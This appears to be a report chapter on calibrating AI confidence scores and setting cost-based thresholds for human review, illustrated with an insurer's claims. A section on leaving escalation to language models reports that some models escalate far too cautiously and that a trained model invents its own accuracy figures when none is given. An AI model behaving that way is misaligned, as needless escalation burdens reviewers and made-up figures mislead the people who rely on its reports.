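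A model's stated confidence is easier to obtain, but its quality varies widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place could answer. They also tested one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Some of the results follow.

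| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

The best models did about as well as the volunteer, but five of the 15 did worse than honest guessing. Flash-Lite was poorly calibrated even though it is a recent model, so buying a new model does not guarantee good calibration. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

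Good calibration on one set of questions doesn't carry over to harder ones. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions, and Scale Labs uses models' stated confidence to calculate their calibration error on it. The reference page *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly with a calibration error of 46%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% correctly with an error of 50%. This measure gives more weight than ECE does to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, and some of the exam's official answers may be wrong, but the difference from the ECEs of 0.069 and 0.086 is still large enough to matter.

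Some of this overconfidence comes from asking a model about its own work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own or as the user's. When asked for a percentage, the models rated their confidence an average of 18 percentage points higher if the answer was presented as their own. Presenting it as the user's reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) in most cases. An insurer could try this with a small change to the prompt, asking the model to rate "a proposed reading of the invoice".

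### Mistakes made with high confidence

The insurer acts automatically only on high-confidence answers, so it needs to know how often those are wrong. A calibration error averaged across all confidence levels can hide this.

Agreement across repeated answers is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers to a science question were the same, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller check on newer models used 48 questions with ten answers each. At the same level of agreement, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time. Opus's answers agreed with each other more often than Sonnet's but were slightly less accurate. A few of the official answers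 may be wrong, which would inflate these error rates.

Repeating a question removes random slips, but not a mistake that the model makes each time. If the model infers a burst from "replaced pipe", it will probably do so in all ten readings of the invoice. Another company's model may share the mistake, as it can when it is used to judge outputs. In Ding's check, gpt-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong answer on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong.

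A model's stated confidence can be unreliable. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. At the highest confidence level, the calibration error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Several older models had errors of 0.7 to 0.9 within individual confidence levels, and the paper warns that it would be unsafe to act on high confidence alone from the overconfident models. An insurer could reasonably automate decisions based on GPT-5.2's top rating for such a task, but would need to test the other models before doing the same with them.

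No method is consistently best. Ding compared three scores on 50 questions and found agreement the best at ranking, but the differences were well within the margin of error. Combining the three gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13, compared with 0.30 or more for each alone. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), a score based on the consistency of GPT-4o's judgements had an ECE of 0.30 on scientific claims, while stated confidence and token probability both had 0.37. None of these would be good enough to use uncorrected.

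The insurer can also train an error predictor. It has people mark a few thousand of the language model's invoice readings as right or wrong, then trains a small model to predict the errors. The inputs can include the token probability, the rate of agreement and facts about the case, such as whether the invoice is handwritten. The small model can then learn that a 95% score from the language model is less reliable on handwritten invoices. I think this method suits insurers better than the others because they already have claims that people can label, but there is less evidence for it.

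*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a related method, which trains models to express better-calibrated confidence and then averages the stated figures across repeated answers. The ECE fell from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar kinds. Calibration on unfamiliar questions after training was still slightly worse than on familiar ones before training, so the insurer still needs its input checks for unfamiliar documents.

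### One curve for everybody

A reliability table that pools all customers can look perfect while the score is wrong for some of them. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 claims a 6% probability of being invalid, and 60 of them are invalid. Only 4 (2%) of the 200 claims from customers writing in a second language are invalid, compared with 56 (7%) of the other 800.

With a review threshold of 0.05, all 1,000 claims go to a person. An accurate score for the second-language customers would be 0.02, so the software would pay them at once. Instead they wait, and reviewers spend about 27 hours on their claims, nearly all of which are valid.

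The score can also understate a group's risk. Suppose another 1,000 claims have a p of 0.04 and 40 are invalid, but 24 of the invalid ones are among 200 claims for old houses. The true rate for old houses is 12%, so a reviewer should see those claims, but under the same threshold the insurer pays them all without review. The insurer then makes some wrong payments. If a hospital's model understated one group's risk of disease, the hospital could send patients home without a doctor checking the result.

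Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern across easy and hard questions. They asked 11 models to predict how long a person would live, and how likely the prediction was to fall within a given range. For a range of one year either side, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years either side, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Averaging these two results gives 57% stated against 51% true, a small gap that hides larger errors in opposite directions.

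The insurer therefore needs a reliability table for each group it is concerned about, which is difficult for small groups. If 4 of 200 checked claims are invalid, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%, so the insurer should check extra claims from small groups instead of relying on a sample of all customers.

If the score is wrong for old houses, the best correction is to give the model the building's age. The insurer could also fit a separate recalibration curve for old houses if it has enough labelled claims. For second-language customers, a separate curve raises the same questions under discrimination law as a separate cutoff, so improving the data is safer. Even a well-calibrated score will usually send a larger share of valid claims from old houses for review if invalid claims are more common there.

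### Why "review everything under 90%" has no fixed meaning

Organisations often write confidence thresholds as round numbers. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* gives an example in which predictions with confidence above 95% go ahead automatically, those from 70% to 95% may get extra checks or human review, and those below 70% get extensive oversight. Its warning that many models' scores are poorly calibrated matters more than these percentages.

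The insurer's claims show why. The rule sends a claim for review when confidence is under 90%, which means p is above 0.10. With the raw scores, it sends only the 2,000 claims a month at 0.40, and 5.75% of the automatic payments are wrong. The isotonic correction keeps the same claims in the same order but raises the middle group's p from 0.05 to 0.12. The rule then sends 5,000 claims a month for review, and 2% of the automatic payments are wrong.

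Language models make the rule even less stable. Kim and Kang's results suggest that a new prompt alone can move token scores across the threshold. Stated confidence also tends to be rounded. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%. Raising a threshold from 91% to 94% might therefore change almost nothing, while raising it from 94% to 96% could send a large block of cases to reviewers.

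A written rule should therefore name the model version, the prompt, the method that produces the score and the error rate found above the threshold on checked cases. If the model version, prompt or scoring method changes, the insurer has to measure the error rate again before it keeps the threshold. It also has to repeat the measurement periodically even if the software stays the same, because a score can lose its calibration as the claims change.

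## Setting the review threshold from the costs of error

Once p is calibrated, the insurer can compare the expected cost of an error with the price of a review. The rule for this comparison comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading as a decision in which each possible result has a cost fixed beforehand. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for when such a machine should give no answer.

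### Comparing an error with a review

Suppose software acts on a case without review. The expected cost is r, the probability that the action is wrong, multiplied by C, the cost of an error. If a person who never makes mistakes reviews the case instead, the cost is h, the price of the review. Chow's rule is to review the case when acting would cost more:

r × C > h, or r > h / C

A wrong payment costs the insurer 500 euros and a review costs 25, so the insurer should review a proposed payment when the chance of an error exceeds 25/500, or 5%. The software should pay without review only when its confidence in the payment is at least 95%.

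DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that the threshold set from the costs of error has a lower expected cost than any other if the confidence scores are calibrated. They also show that the cost rises with the size of any consistent bias in the scores. For example, if every score is three points too high, a 95% threshold lets through cases whose true confidence is only 92%.

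The scores don't have to be accurate everywhere, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. The insurer's decision is the same whether a claim has a p of 0.001 or 0.01, but it changes between 0.04 and 0.06.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and reviews if the probabilities are wrong near the threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues prefer to set the threshold from measured error rates and the costs. The insurer could use a simple version of this method by calculating what each possible threshold would have cost on its 1,000 checked claims and choosing the cheapest. The result depends on how many checked claims lie near the threshold.

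### When one error costs more than the other

The software could also refuse a claim, if the insurer allowed it. Automatic payment has an expected cost of 500p, and automatic refusal has an expected cost of 2,000(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.8. Without reviewers, the insurer should pay a claim with a p of 0.7, although it is probably invalid, because paying costs 350 euros on average and refusing costs 600. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, similarly points out that a bank can be right to decline a large card transaction that is probably legitimate.

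Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state Chow's rule in a form that works for any table of costs. First find the automatic action with the lowest expected cost, then review the case if that cost exceeds the price of a review. For the insurer, this gives two limits:

- Below 0.8, the cheaper automatic action is to pay. Review costs less than paying when 500p > 25, so p must be above 0.05.
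- Above 0.8, the cheaper automatic action is to refuse. Review costs less than refusing when 2,000(1 − p) > 25, so p must be below 0.9875.

The review zone therefore runs from 0.05 to 0.9875. It extends further on the side where errors are more expensive. The software can pay when its chance of being wrong is 5% or less, but can refuse only when that chance is 1.25% or less. If both errors cost 500 euros, the zone would be symmetrical, from 0.05 to 0.95.

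Review is most valuable at 0.8, where either automatic action would cost 400 euros. If a review cost more than 400 euros, it would never be worth doing.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers sometimes get claims wrong, and their mistakes cost as much as the software's. Suppose the insurer's reviewers are right 95% of the time, and that they err equally often on valid and invalid claims. The expected cost of a review is then its price plus the cost of the reviewer's errors:

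25 + 0.05 × [500p + 2,000(1 − p)] = 125 − 75p

The table compares the options, in euros per claim.

| p | Pay automatically | Refuse automatically | Perfect review | Review at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 15 | 1,940 | 25 | 122.75 |
| 0.12 | 60 | 1,760 | 25 | 116 |
| 0.50 | 250 | 1,000 | 25 | 87.50 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 400 | 25 | 65 |
| 0.99 | 495 | 20 | 25 | 50.75 |

Paying and reviewing cost the same when 500p = 125 − 75p, which gives p = 125/575, or 0.217. Refusing and reviewing cost the same when 2,000(1 − p) = 125 − 75p, which gives p = 1,875/1,925, or 0.974. The range in which review costs least has narrowed at both ends, but mostly at the lower end.

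This is because most claims with a low p are valid, so a reviewer has few invalid claims to catch and many valid ones they could refuse by mistake, at a cost of 2,000 euros each. At a p of 0.05, wrong refusals alone cost an average of 95 euros per claim reviewed, nearly four times the price of the review. When reviewers are less accurate, a claim has to be more uncertain before review is worthwhile.

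| Reviewer accuracy | Review zone |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.050 to 0.988 |
| 99% | 0.087 to 0.985 |
| 95% | 0.217 to 0.974 |
| 90% | 0.346 to 0.959 |
| 80% | 0.531 to 0.926 |

Below about 53% accuracy the zone disappears, since the insurer would be paying for little better than a coin toss.

The lower limit has a large effect on cost. On the corrected scores, 5,000 of the insurer's monthly claims have a p of 0.02, 3,000 have 0.12 and 2,000 have 0.50. If its reviewers are 95% accurate but it keeps the threshold of 0.05 meant for perfect reviewers, errors and reviews cost 573,000 euros a month. A threshold of 0.217 reduces this to 405,000. The saving comes entirely from the middle group, whose claims cost an average of 60 euros each when paid without review and 116 when reviewed. The higher threshold also cuts the number of claims to review from 5,000 to 2,000, which is still slightly more than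 the staff have time for.

The insurer requires a person to decide every refusal. This rule replaces the upper limit, so claims with a p above 0.974 also go to a person. At a p of 0.99, this costs about 31 euros more per claim than automatic refusal. The extra cost is never more than 50 euros per claim, so the insurer can budget for it.

Reviewers probably don't err equally often on valid and invalid claims, though it is convenient to assume they do. The threshold is 0.096 if a reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of valid claims and misses 10% of invalid ones, and 0.324 if those rates are swapped. An insurer that measures its reviewers' accuracy should therefore record the two kinds of error separately, because using a single percentage could make the threshold wrong by a factor of three.

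The same reasoning applies when an AI agent hands work to a more capable system or person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for a junior agent partway through a task, which should escalate when its probability of success falls below:

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the senior's reliability, γ is the cost of escalating, L is the loss from an error, T − t is the number of steps remaining and κ is the cost of each step. If q is 0.95, γ is 25 euros and L is 500 euros, an agent with no steps left should escalate when its confidence is below 0.90. If finishing the task would cost another 10 euros, the threshold rises to 0.92, because escalating saves that money.

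An insurer that used this formula would review claims with a p above 0.10, compared with 0.217 in its own calculation. The formula has only one error cost, so it sets the cost of a reviewer's wrong refusal at 500 euros instead of 2,000.

### When review raises accuracy but costs more

Organisations often justify human review by saying it makes decisions more accurate. Yu and colleagues show that it does so if and only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases the model escalates. The model's overall accuracy is the wrong comparison, because the escalated cases may be much harder than the rest.

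For the insurer's 3,000 claims with a p of 0.12, automatic payment is right 88% of the time, so reviewers who are right 95% of the time would improve on it. For the 5,000 claims with a p of 0.02, automatic payment is right 98% of the time, so the same reviewers would make the decisions worse.

But higher accuracy does not guarantee lower costs. Take 100 claims from the middle group, of which 12 are invalid. If the insurer pays them all, it makes 12 errors, which cost 6,000 euros. If it reviews them all, it makes only five errors on average, but 4.4 of those are wrong refusals, which cost 8,800 euros. The remaining wrong payments cost 300 euros and the reviews cost 2,500, for a total of 11,600 euros, nearly twice as much as without review.

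### The Columbia River study

Yu and colleagues tested these rules on a task with real measurements, invented costs and simulated reviewers. The model predicted whether the Columbia River at The Dalles, in the north-western United States, would be warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water above that temperature can harm migrating salmon. The inputs were daily weather from Portland's airport and river measurements such as flow, from August to November each year from 1996 to 2024. They trained the model on 1,086 days before 2011, used 488 days from 2011 to 2014 for calibration, and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards. The model was right on 92.7% of the test days.

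They assumed that missing a warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs three and an expert review costs one. If the reviewer is always right, Chow's rule sends a day predicted to be cool for review when the risk of error exceeds 1%, and a day predicted to be warm when it exceeds 33%.

The main question was whether a richer measure of risk than the model's own confidence would lower the cost. The error predictor tested was trained on six groups of signals, including disagreement between models and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.869, but it cost more to use.

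| Method | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule on the model's confidence | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| Learned error predictor | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Cost-sensitive cutoff, no review | None | 0.596 |
| Older hand-built heuristic | 74.8% | 1.244 |

A perfect review costs one unit, so the rest of each figure is the cost of errors. The errors that the learned predictor let through cost 0.127 units a day, compared with 0.106 for Chow's rule, even though the predictor used many more reviews. Yu and colleagues point to the 1% threshold as the reason. The predictor learned from 1,195 days, about 8% of them errors, which is very little evidence for telling a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. AUROC averages over the whole range of scores, so it can improve even if predictions near the threshold do not.

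In the third row of the table, requiring more certainty before predicting a cool day, with no reviewers, gave a cost of 0.596. The ordinary cutoff of 50% with no reviewers gave a cost of about 2.6, a figure implied by the savings reported in the paper. Most of the benefit therefore came from taking the unequal costs into account, and review added a smaller amount. An organisation should try changing the cutoff first, because it is cheaper than adding reviewers and because the organisation might otherwise credit reviewers with savings that a better cutoff would have produced alone. The heuristic in the last row caught 93.2% of the model's errors, more than any other method, but its cost was twice that of having no reviewers.

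The result in favour of Chow's rule did not hold for every model. When the researchers repeated the test with 12 off-the-shelf models, the learned predictor had a lower cost than plain confidence on six of them, as did a much simpler correction that only recalibrated each model's confidence separately for the two predictions. The learned predictor beat this correction on seven of the 12 models, but its average cost was 0.008 units a day higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On a model the researchers deliberately made overconfident, the learned predictor cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566. An insurer with a poorly calibrated score might see a similar gain, but recalibration would be the first thing to try.

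The results with simulated reviewers matched the break-even condition. The model was right on 93.05% of the days that the learned predictor escalated, so reviewers had to be right more often than that to improve overall accuracy. With 90% accurate reviewers, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3%, and with 95% accurate ones it rose to 93.6%. When the rule weights a miss as heavily as 100 reviews, it escalates many days on which the model is very probably right, which is why the model's accuracy on the escalated days was about the same as its accuracy overall.

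Adjusting the threshold for the reviewers' accuracy also helped. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, it reduced the share of days reviewed from 44.0% to 36.8% and the cost from 1.994 to 1.563. That cost is still far higher than the 0.596 for a better cutoff and no reviewers.

The researchers then tested the system at ten other river stations, where the model was wrong on between 33.6% and 82.8% of days. The check for unfamiliar inputs flagged every day at these stations, so a person reviewed every prediction, at a cost of one unit a day. Full review had the lowest cost at eight stations, but another learned method did better on the Clearwater and Snake rivers. Chow's rule, applied to the model's confidence, sent between 8.2% and 35.6% of days to review. It never had the lowest cost, because the model remained confident in many wrong predictions.

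The eight wins depend on perfect reviewers with unlimited time. When every method had to review the same fixed share of days, no method was consistently best. The check had detected that the rivers were unfamiliar, but it did not identify which days were risky. An insurer that enters a new country should likewise expect to review nearly everything at first, and use those reviews to recalibrate.

The study covers one environmental task with assumed costs. The task isn't hard, since a model given only the month was right 94.1% of the time, more often than the main model. The simulated reviewers erred at random, whereas real ones probably make more mistakes on difficult cases. The study is still good evidence that a better error ranking doesn't always lower costs, because one counterexample is enough to show that. The insurer would have to test on its own data whether Chow's rule beats a learned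 predictor on insurance claims.

### Leaving the choice to a language model

The insurer's agent could decide for itself when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this choice, using records of hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film ratings. Each model read a note on how accurate such predictions usually were, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate it.

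The researchers used each model's choices to estimate the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two models were so cautious that their estimates exceeded 100%. Neither model size nor family predicted the result, so an insurer that switches models may change its review threshold without knowing it.

Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models more than others. The prompt said that an error costs four times as much as an escalation, which makes the right threshold 75%. With this statement, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice 63.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% without it. When it could also reason at length, the rate rose to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini reached 87.1% with both the statement and extended reasoning.

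Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation made its choices almost perfect, even on a kind of task left out of the training. But the note supplied the accuracy figure. Without the note, the model made up its own figures, and the share of right choices fell to about 84%. Comparing a reliable probability with a threshold takes one line of ordinary code, so it is hard to see why the insurer would leave that step to a language model.

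### How far the threshold moves

All the insurer's costs are estimates, so it needs to know which of them affect the threshold most. The table shows the lower threshold when one figure doubles and the others stay the same.

| Change | Perfect reviewers | 95% accurate reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.217 |
| Wrong payment costs 1,000 euros | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Wrong refusal costs 4,000 euros | 0.050 | 0.333 |
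| Review costs 50 euros | 0.100 | 0.261 |
| Reviewers' error rate rises to 10% | Not applicable | 0.346 |
| All three costs double | 0.050 | 0.217 |

The threshold depends only on the ratios between the three costs, so doubling all of them leaves it unchanged. The insurer can therefore express each harm as a number of reviews instead of in euros, as Yu and colleagues did. The cost it assigns to a review matters less than either error cost, and the reviewers' error rate matters most.

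In the row for wrong refusals, giving more weight to harm to customers raises the threshold, so fewer claims go to a person. This may be surprising. It happens because only people can refuse claims here, so sending a valid claim to a reviewer exposes the customer to a mistake that automatic payment would have avoided. In a company whose software refused claims, giving more weight to this harm would also raise the upper limit and send more proposed refusals for review.

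A threshold can move a long way without much effect on costs. If a wrong payment cost 1,000 euros, the threshold would be 0.119, and the insurer would have to review all 3,000 claims at 0.12. Each of those claims would have an expected cost of 120 euros if paid without review and would cost 119 euros to review, so reviewing them all would save about 3,000 euros a month but add 400 hours of work. Near the threshold the two options always cost about the same, so a small mistake in the figures does little financial harm, though it can greatly increase the workload. An insurer with a large block of claims close to its threshold should decide whether to review them on other grounds, such as how long customers wait.

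Human review is more worthwhile when mistakes are costly. In the Columbia River study, raising the cost of a miss from 1 to 500 units increased the share of days reviewed from 1.7% to 44.0%. At a miss cost of 5, the learned predictor's reviews cost slightly more than the errors they prevented. At 100, the system cost 78.4% less than automation with the ordinary cutoff.

The insurer's 500 euros is also an average. A wrong payment on a 60-euro invoice loses 60 euros, while one on a flooded ground floor might lose 5,000. With everything else unchanged, including the 2,000 euros for a wrong refusal, the threshold is 0.80 for the small claim and 0.026 for the large one. A formula that uses each claim's amount is only slightly harder to program than a single threshold, and it directs reviewers to the claims where their time is worth most.

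### Putting a number on harm to customers

The insurer can easily price a review because it pays its reviewers by the hour, but a wrong refusal is much harder to price. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores*, note that even the cost of abstaining can be difficult to determine. Franc and colleagues say the same of cases where errors and reviews are measured in different units, such as injuries and working hours. An organisation that cannot agree on a price can set a limit on its error rate instead, but must then justify that limit.

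Those who do set prices on errors can easily measure them from inconsistent starting points. Elkan's example is a published table of costs for German bank loans, in which lending to someone who defaults costs the bank five units, turning away a good customer costs one, and a correct decision costs nothing. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged whoever the applicant is, so the one unit is profit the bank never made, while the five are money it lost. If the bank lends to one good customer and one who defaults, and refuses one of each, it ends up eight units worse off than if it had lent to four good customers. The table shows a difference of six. The bank would still lend to the right people, since either way of counting favours a loan when the risk of default is below one in six, but it would misjudge how much its policy was costing.

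An insurer's threshold can also depend on the baseline from which it measures costs. When the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, it keeps about 500 euros that it owes the customer. If the finance department counted this as a saving, the cost of a wrong refusal would drop from 2,000 euros to 1,500, and the threshold would fall to 0.182. The insurer should measure costs from what each customer is owed, so that keeping the money never counts as a gain.

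A worse problem with the 2,000 euros is that it covers only the company's costs. Wrongly refusing a customer who is ill, doesn't know she can complain, or has no other insurer to go to may cost the company almost nothing, even though she may suffer most from living with a ruined kitchen. If the insurer estimated a separate cost for each customer, the formula would protect those most likely to sue. The insurer should use the same figure for everyone and add the harm to the customer: the repair she has to borrow for, the days of work she misses, and the weeks without a kitchen.

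Medicine has the longest experience with such estimates, and the results are not encouraging. Doctors often have to treat a possible disease before they can confirm it. The therapeutic threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of this threshold for tuberculosis. Calculations from the harms and benefits generally put it at 2% to 3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20% to 50%.

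One explanation is that the physicians gave more weight to harm they caused than to harm they allowed, so a death from an unnecessary drug seemed worse to them than a death from an untreated infection. In one of the studies, with 28 health workers in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the workers' intuitive figure of 52.5%. The review does not establish whether the remaining gap arises because the formula leaves out things that matter or because people are poor at combining probabilities.

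Another study in the review inferred the threshold from clinicians' decisions rather than asking them for a number. The clinicians chose what to do in hypothetical cases of patients with HIV, whose probability of tuberculosis varied. For hospital patients with possible lung disease, the threshold was 3.4% if their condition was unstable and 79.6% if it was stable. An insurer could do something similar with claims, and could include customers as well as staff.

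The insurer can also work backwards from a proposed threshold. If a manager wants to review only claims with a p above 0.5, and the other figures stay the same, the insurer must be valuing a wrong refusal at 8,500 euros. The manager may be willing to defend that figure or may never have considered it. When the calculated and proposed thresholds are far apart, the discussion should turn to the value each one implies for the harms involved.

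### Who should choose the figures

Every review threshold reflects someone's judgment of how bad each kind of error is. A programmer who leaves a cutoff at its default of 0.5 has treated a wrong payment and a wrong refusal as equally bad, usually without being asked to decide. The finance department knows what a wrong payment costs but has a reason to underestimate the harm of a wrong refusal. Reviewers know the cases but have a stake in how many they are sent. None of these groups should make the judgment alone.

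*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold varies with the weight that individual clinicians and informed patients give to the risks, and that there is no agreed way to determine it. A patient can discuss her threshold with her doctor, but an insurer cannot negotiate one with each of 10,000 claimants. The nearest substitute is to let people who speak for customers, such as complaints staff or a consumer organisation, help decide how much weight to give a wrong refusal. A senior manager should then approve the weights, with written reasons and a review date.

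Some people will object to setting the threshold by cost at all. A customer with a valid claim is entitled to payment, even if checking her claim costs 25 euros. Adding up costs also allows many small savings to outweigh a serious harm to one person. On this view, rights limit what an organisation may do to save money and should not be counted as another expense.

Refusing to set a price on errors does not avoid the trade-off. Reviewers' time is limited, and every threshold leaves some errors and implies a price for them, whether or not anyone has written it down. But this answers only part of the objection to setting a price, because an organisation can accept that errors are unavoidable and still rule out certain ways of making them.

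The insurer's rule on refusals does this, since no saving on reviews can override it. The cost formula then applies mostly to the insurer's own money, because a wrong automatic payment harms the company and not the claimant. The objection is much stronger where both kinds of error harm the person the decision is about, as when a hospital decides whether to operate.

It applies here to some extent too, because people still refuse valid claims. At a threshold of 0.217, the insurer's 95% accurate reviewers see about 1,000 valid claims a month and wrongly refuse 50 of them. At 0.05, they would see 3,640 and wrongly refuse 182. A customer whose valid claim is refused by a reviewer has already had a human decision, so her remaining protection is an appeal to a different person who has not seen the first reviewer's answer. The 2,000 euros should include the cost of those appeals, but access to them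 should not depend on the sum.

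## Setting the threshold to keep errors under a limit

People can sometimes agree on an acceptable error rate even when they can't agree on what an error costs. A contract or a board might allow at most 5% of automatic payments to go to invalid claims. The organisation then automates as many cases as it can while keeping selective risk, the error rate among automatic decisions, within that limit.

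Franc and colleagues prove that setting a limit on errors leads to the same kind of rule as setting prices. The software ranks cases by risk, acts on those below a threshold and passes the rest on. The two methods differ only in how the threshold is found.

Because the limit applies to an average, some individual decisions can be much riskier than 5%. The insurer's 5,000 monthly claims with a p of 0.02 are well under the limit, but adding all 3,000 claims at 0.12 would raise the error rate to 5.75%, just over it. When cases tie like this, Franc and colleagues' rule accepts a random share of them. The insurer could pay 2,142 of the 3,000, which brings the error rate to 5% and coverage to 71%. Each of those 2,142 claims has a 12% chance of being invalid, but the safer claims offset that risk.

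A lottery between customers with the same score may be hard to defend. The insurer could instead pay the smallest invoices first, provided that small claims are no more likely to be invalid than large ones.

### A risk-coverage curve from ten claims

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at each level of automation. To build one, the insurer sorts checked claims from the lowest p to the highest, then works down the list as if it paid each claim automatically.

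| p | Outcome | Coverage | Wrong payments so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Valid | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.02 | Valid | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.03 | Invalid | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.04 | Valid | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.06 | Valid | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.09 | Valid | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.15 | Valid | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.30 | Invalid | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.45 | Valid | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.70 | Invalid | 100% | 3 | 30% |

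The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among the payments the AI decides, against coverage, the share of all payments it decides. If the limit on selective risk were 15%, the AI could decide at most 70% of payments, and one in seven of those decisions would be wrong.

The error rate goes over the limit at 30% coverage and falls back under it at higher coverage. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that a stricter threshold never increases coverage but doesn't always lower the error rate. Here, moving the threshold from 0.15 to 0.03 would reduce coverage and more than double the error rate, because the model is confident about an invalid claim.

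The area under the curve, here the average of the ten error rates, summarises how well a score ranks the claims. It is 18.7% in this example and would be 6.5% if the score ranked the three invalid claims last. The area is useful for comparing two scores but, like AUROC, it can improve without any improvement at the insurer's threshold.

### Why no errors found does not mean no risk

Ten claims are far too few to produce a reliable curve. With one wrong payment out of seven, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 52%.

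Even a perfect result leaves some risk. If a check of n randomly chosen automatic decisions finds no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 error-free decisions, U is 5.8%, so the insurer cannot conclude that its error rate is under 1%. To do that, it needs 299 error-free decisions. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 299 decisions would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Checking them at 8 minutes each takes about 40 hours. A limit of 0.1% requires about 2,995 error-free decisions, as Lonkar calculates, which would take reviewers about 400 hours to check.

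To support a claim of "under 1%", the insurer needs to check 299 decisions if none are wrong, or 473 if one is. It should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps checking until the result meets the limit could pass by luck.

When there are more errors, the exact method still gives an upper bound above the observed rate. Suppose a new sample of 1,000 claims has the same results as the insurer's earlier one. Of the 500 claims with a p of 0.02, 10 are invalid, so the observed rate is 2% and the upper bound is 3.4%. Because the bound is below 5%, automatic payment of those claims meets a 5% limit.

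If the limit were 6%, the insurer might want to pay the 0.12 group too. The observed rate would then be 46 in 800, or 5.75%, but the upper bound would be 7.3%. Proving that a true rate of 5.75% is under 6% would take more than 20,000 checked payments. An organisation this close to its limit would do better to improve the model than to check more cases.

These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the checks find all of them. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template may all fail in the same way, so they give less evidence than the same number of unrelated invoices. If the checks miss half of the invalid claims, finding no errors in 299 supports only an error rate under 2%.

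### Testing several thresholds without fooling yourself

The 95% confidence applies to a single threshold chosen before anyone looked at the results. Suppose the insurer tests ten thresholds that are all too risky, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Thresholds tested on the same claims share most of their data, so the real figure is usually lower, but it can still be well over 5%.

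The simplest fix is to choose the threshold on one sample and test it once on a fresh one. This requires more labelled claims, and if the test fails, the insurer can't reuse the fresh sample to test an adjusted threshold. Doing so would again mean trying several thresholds on the same claims.

Another fix is to divide the 5% among the tests. With ten thresholds, each test gets 0.5%, and the number of error-free decisions needed to show an error rate under 1% rises from 299 to 528.

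Fixed-order testing lets the insurer test each threshold at the full 5%. The insurer lists its thresholds before seeing the results, starting with one it expects to pass. It tests them in order, stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. It can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

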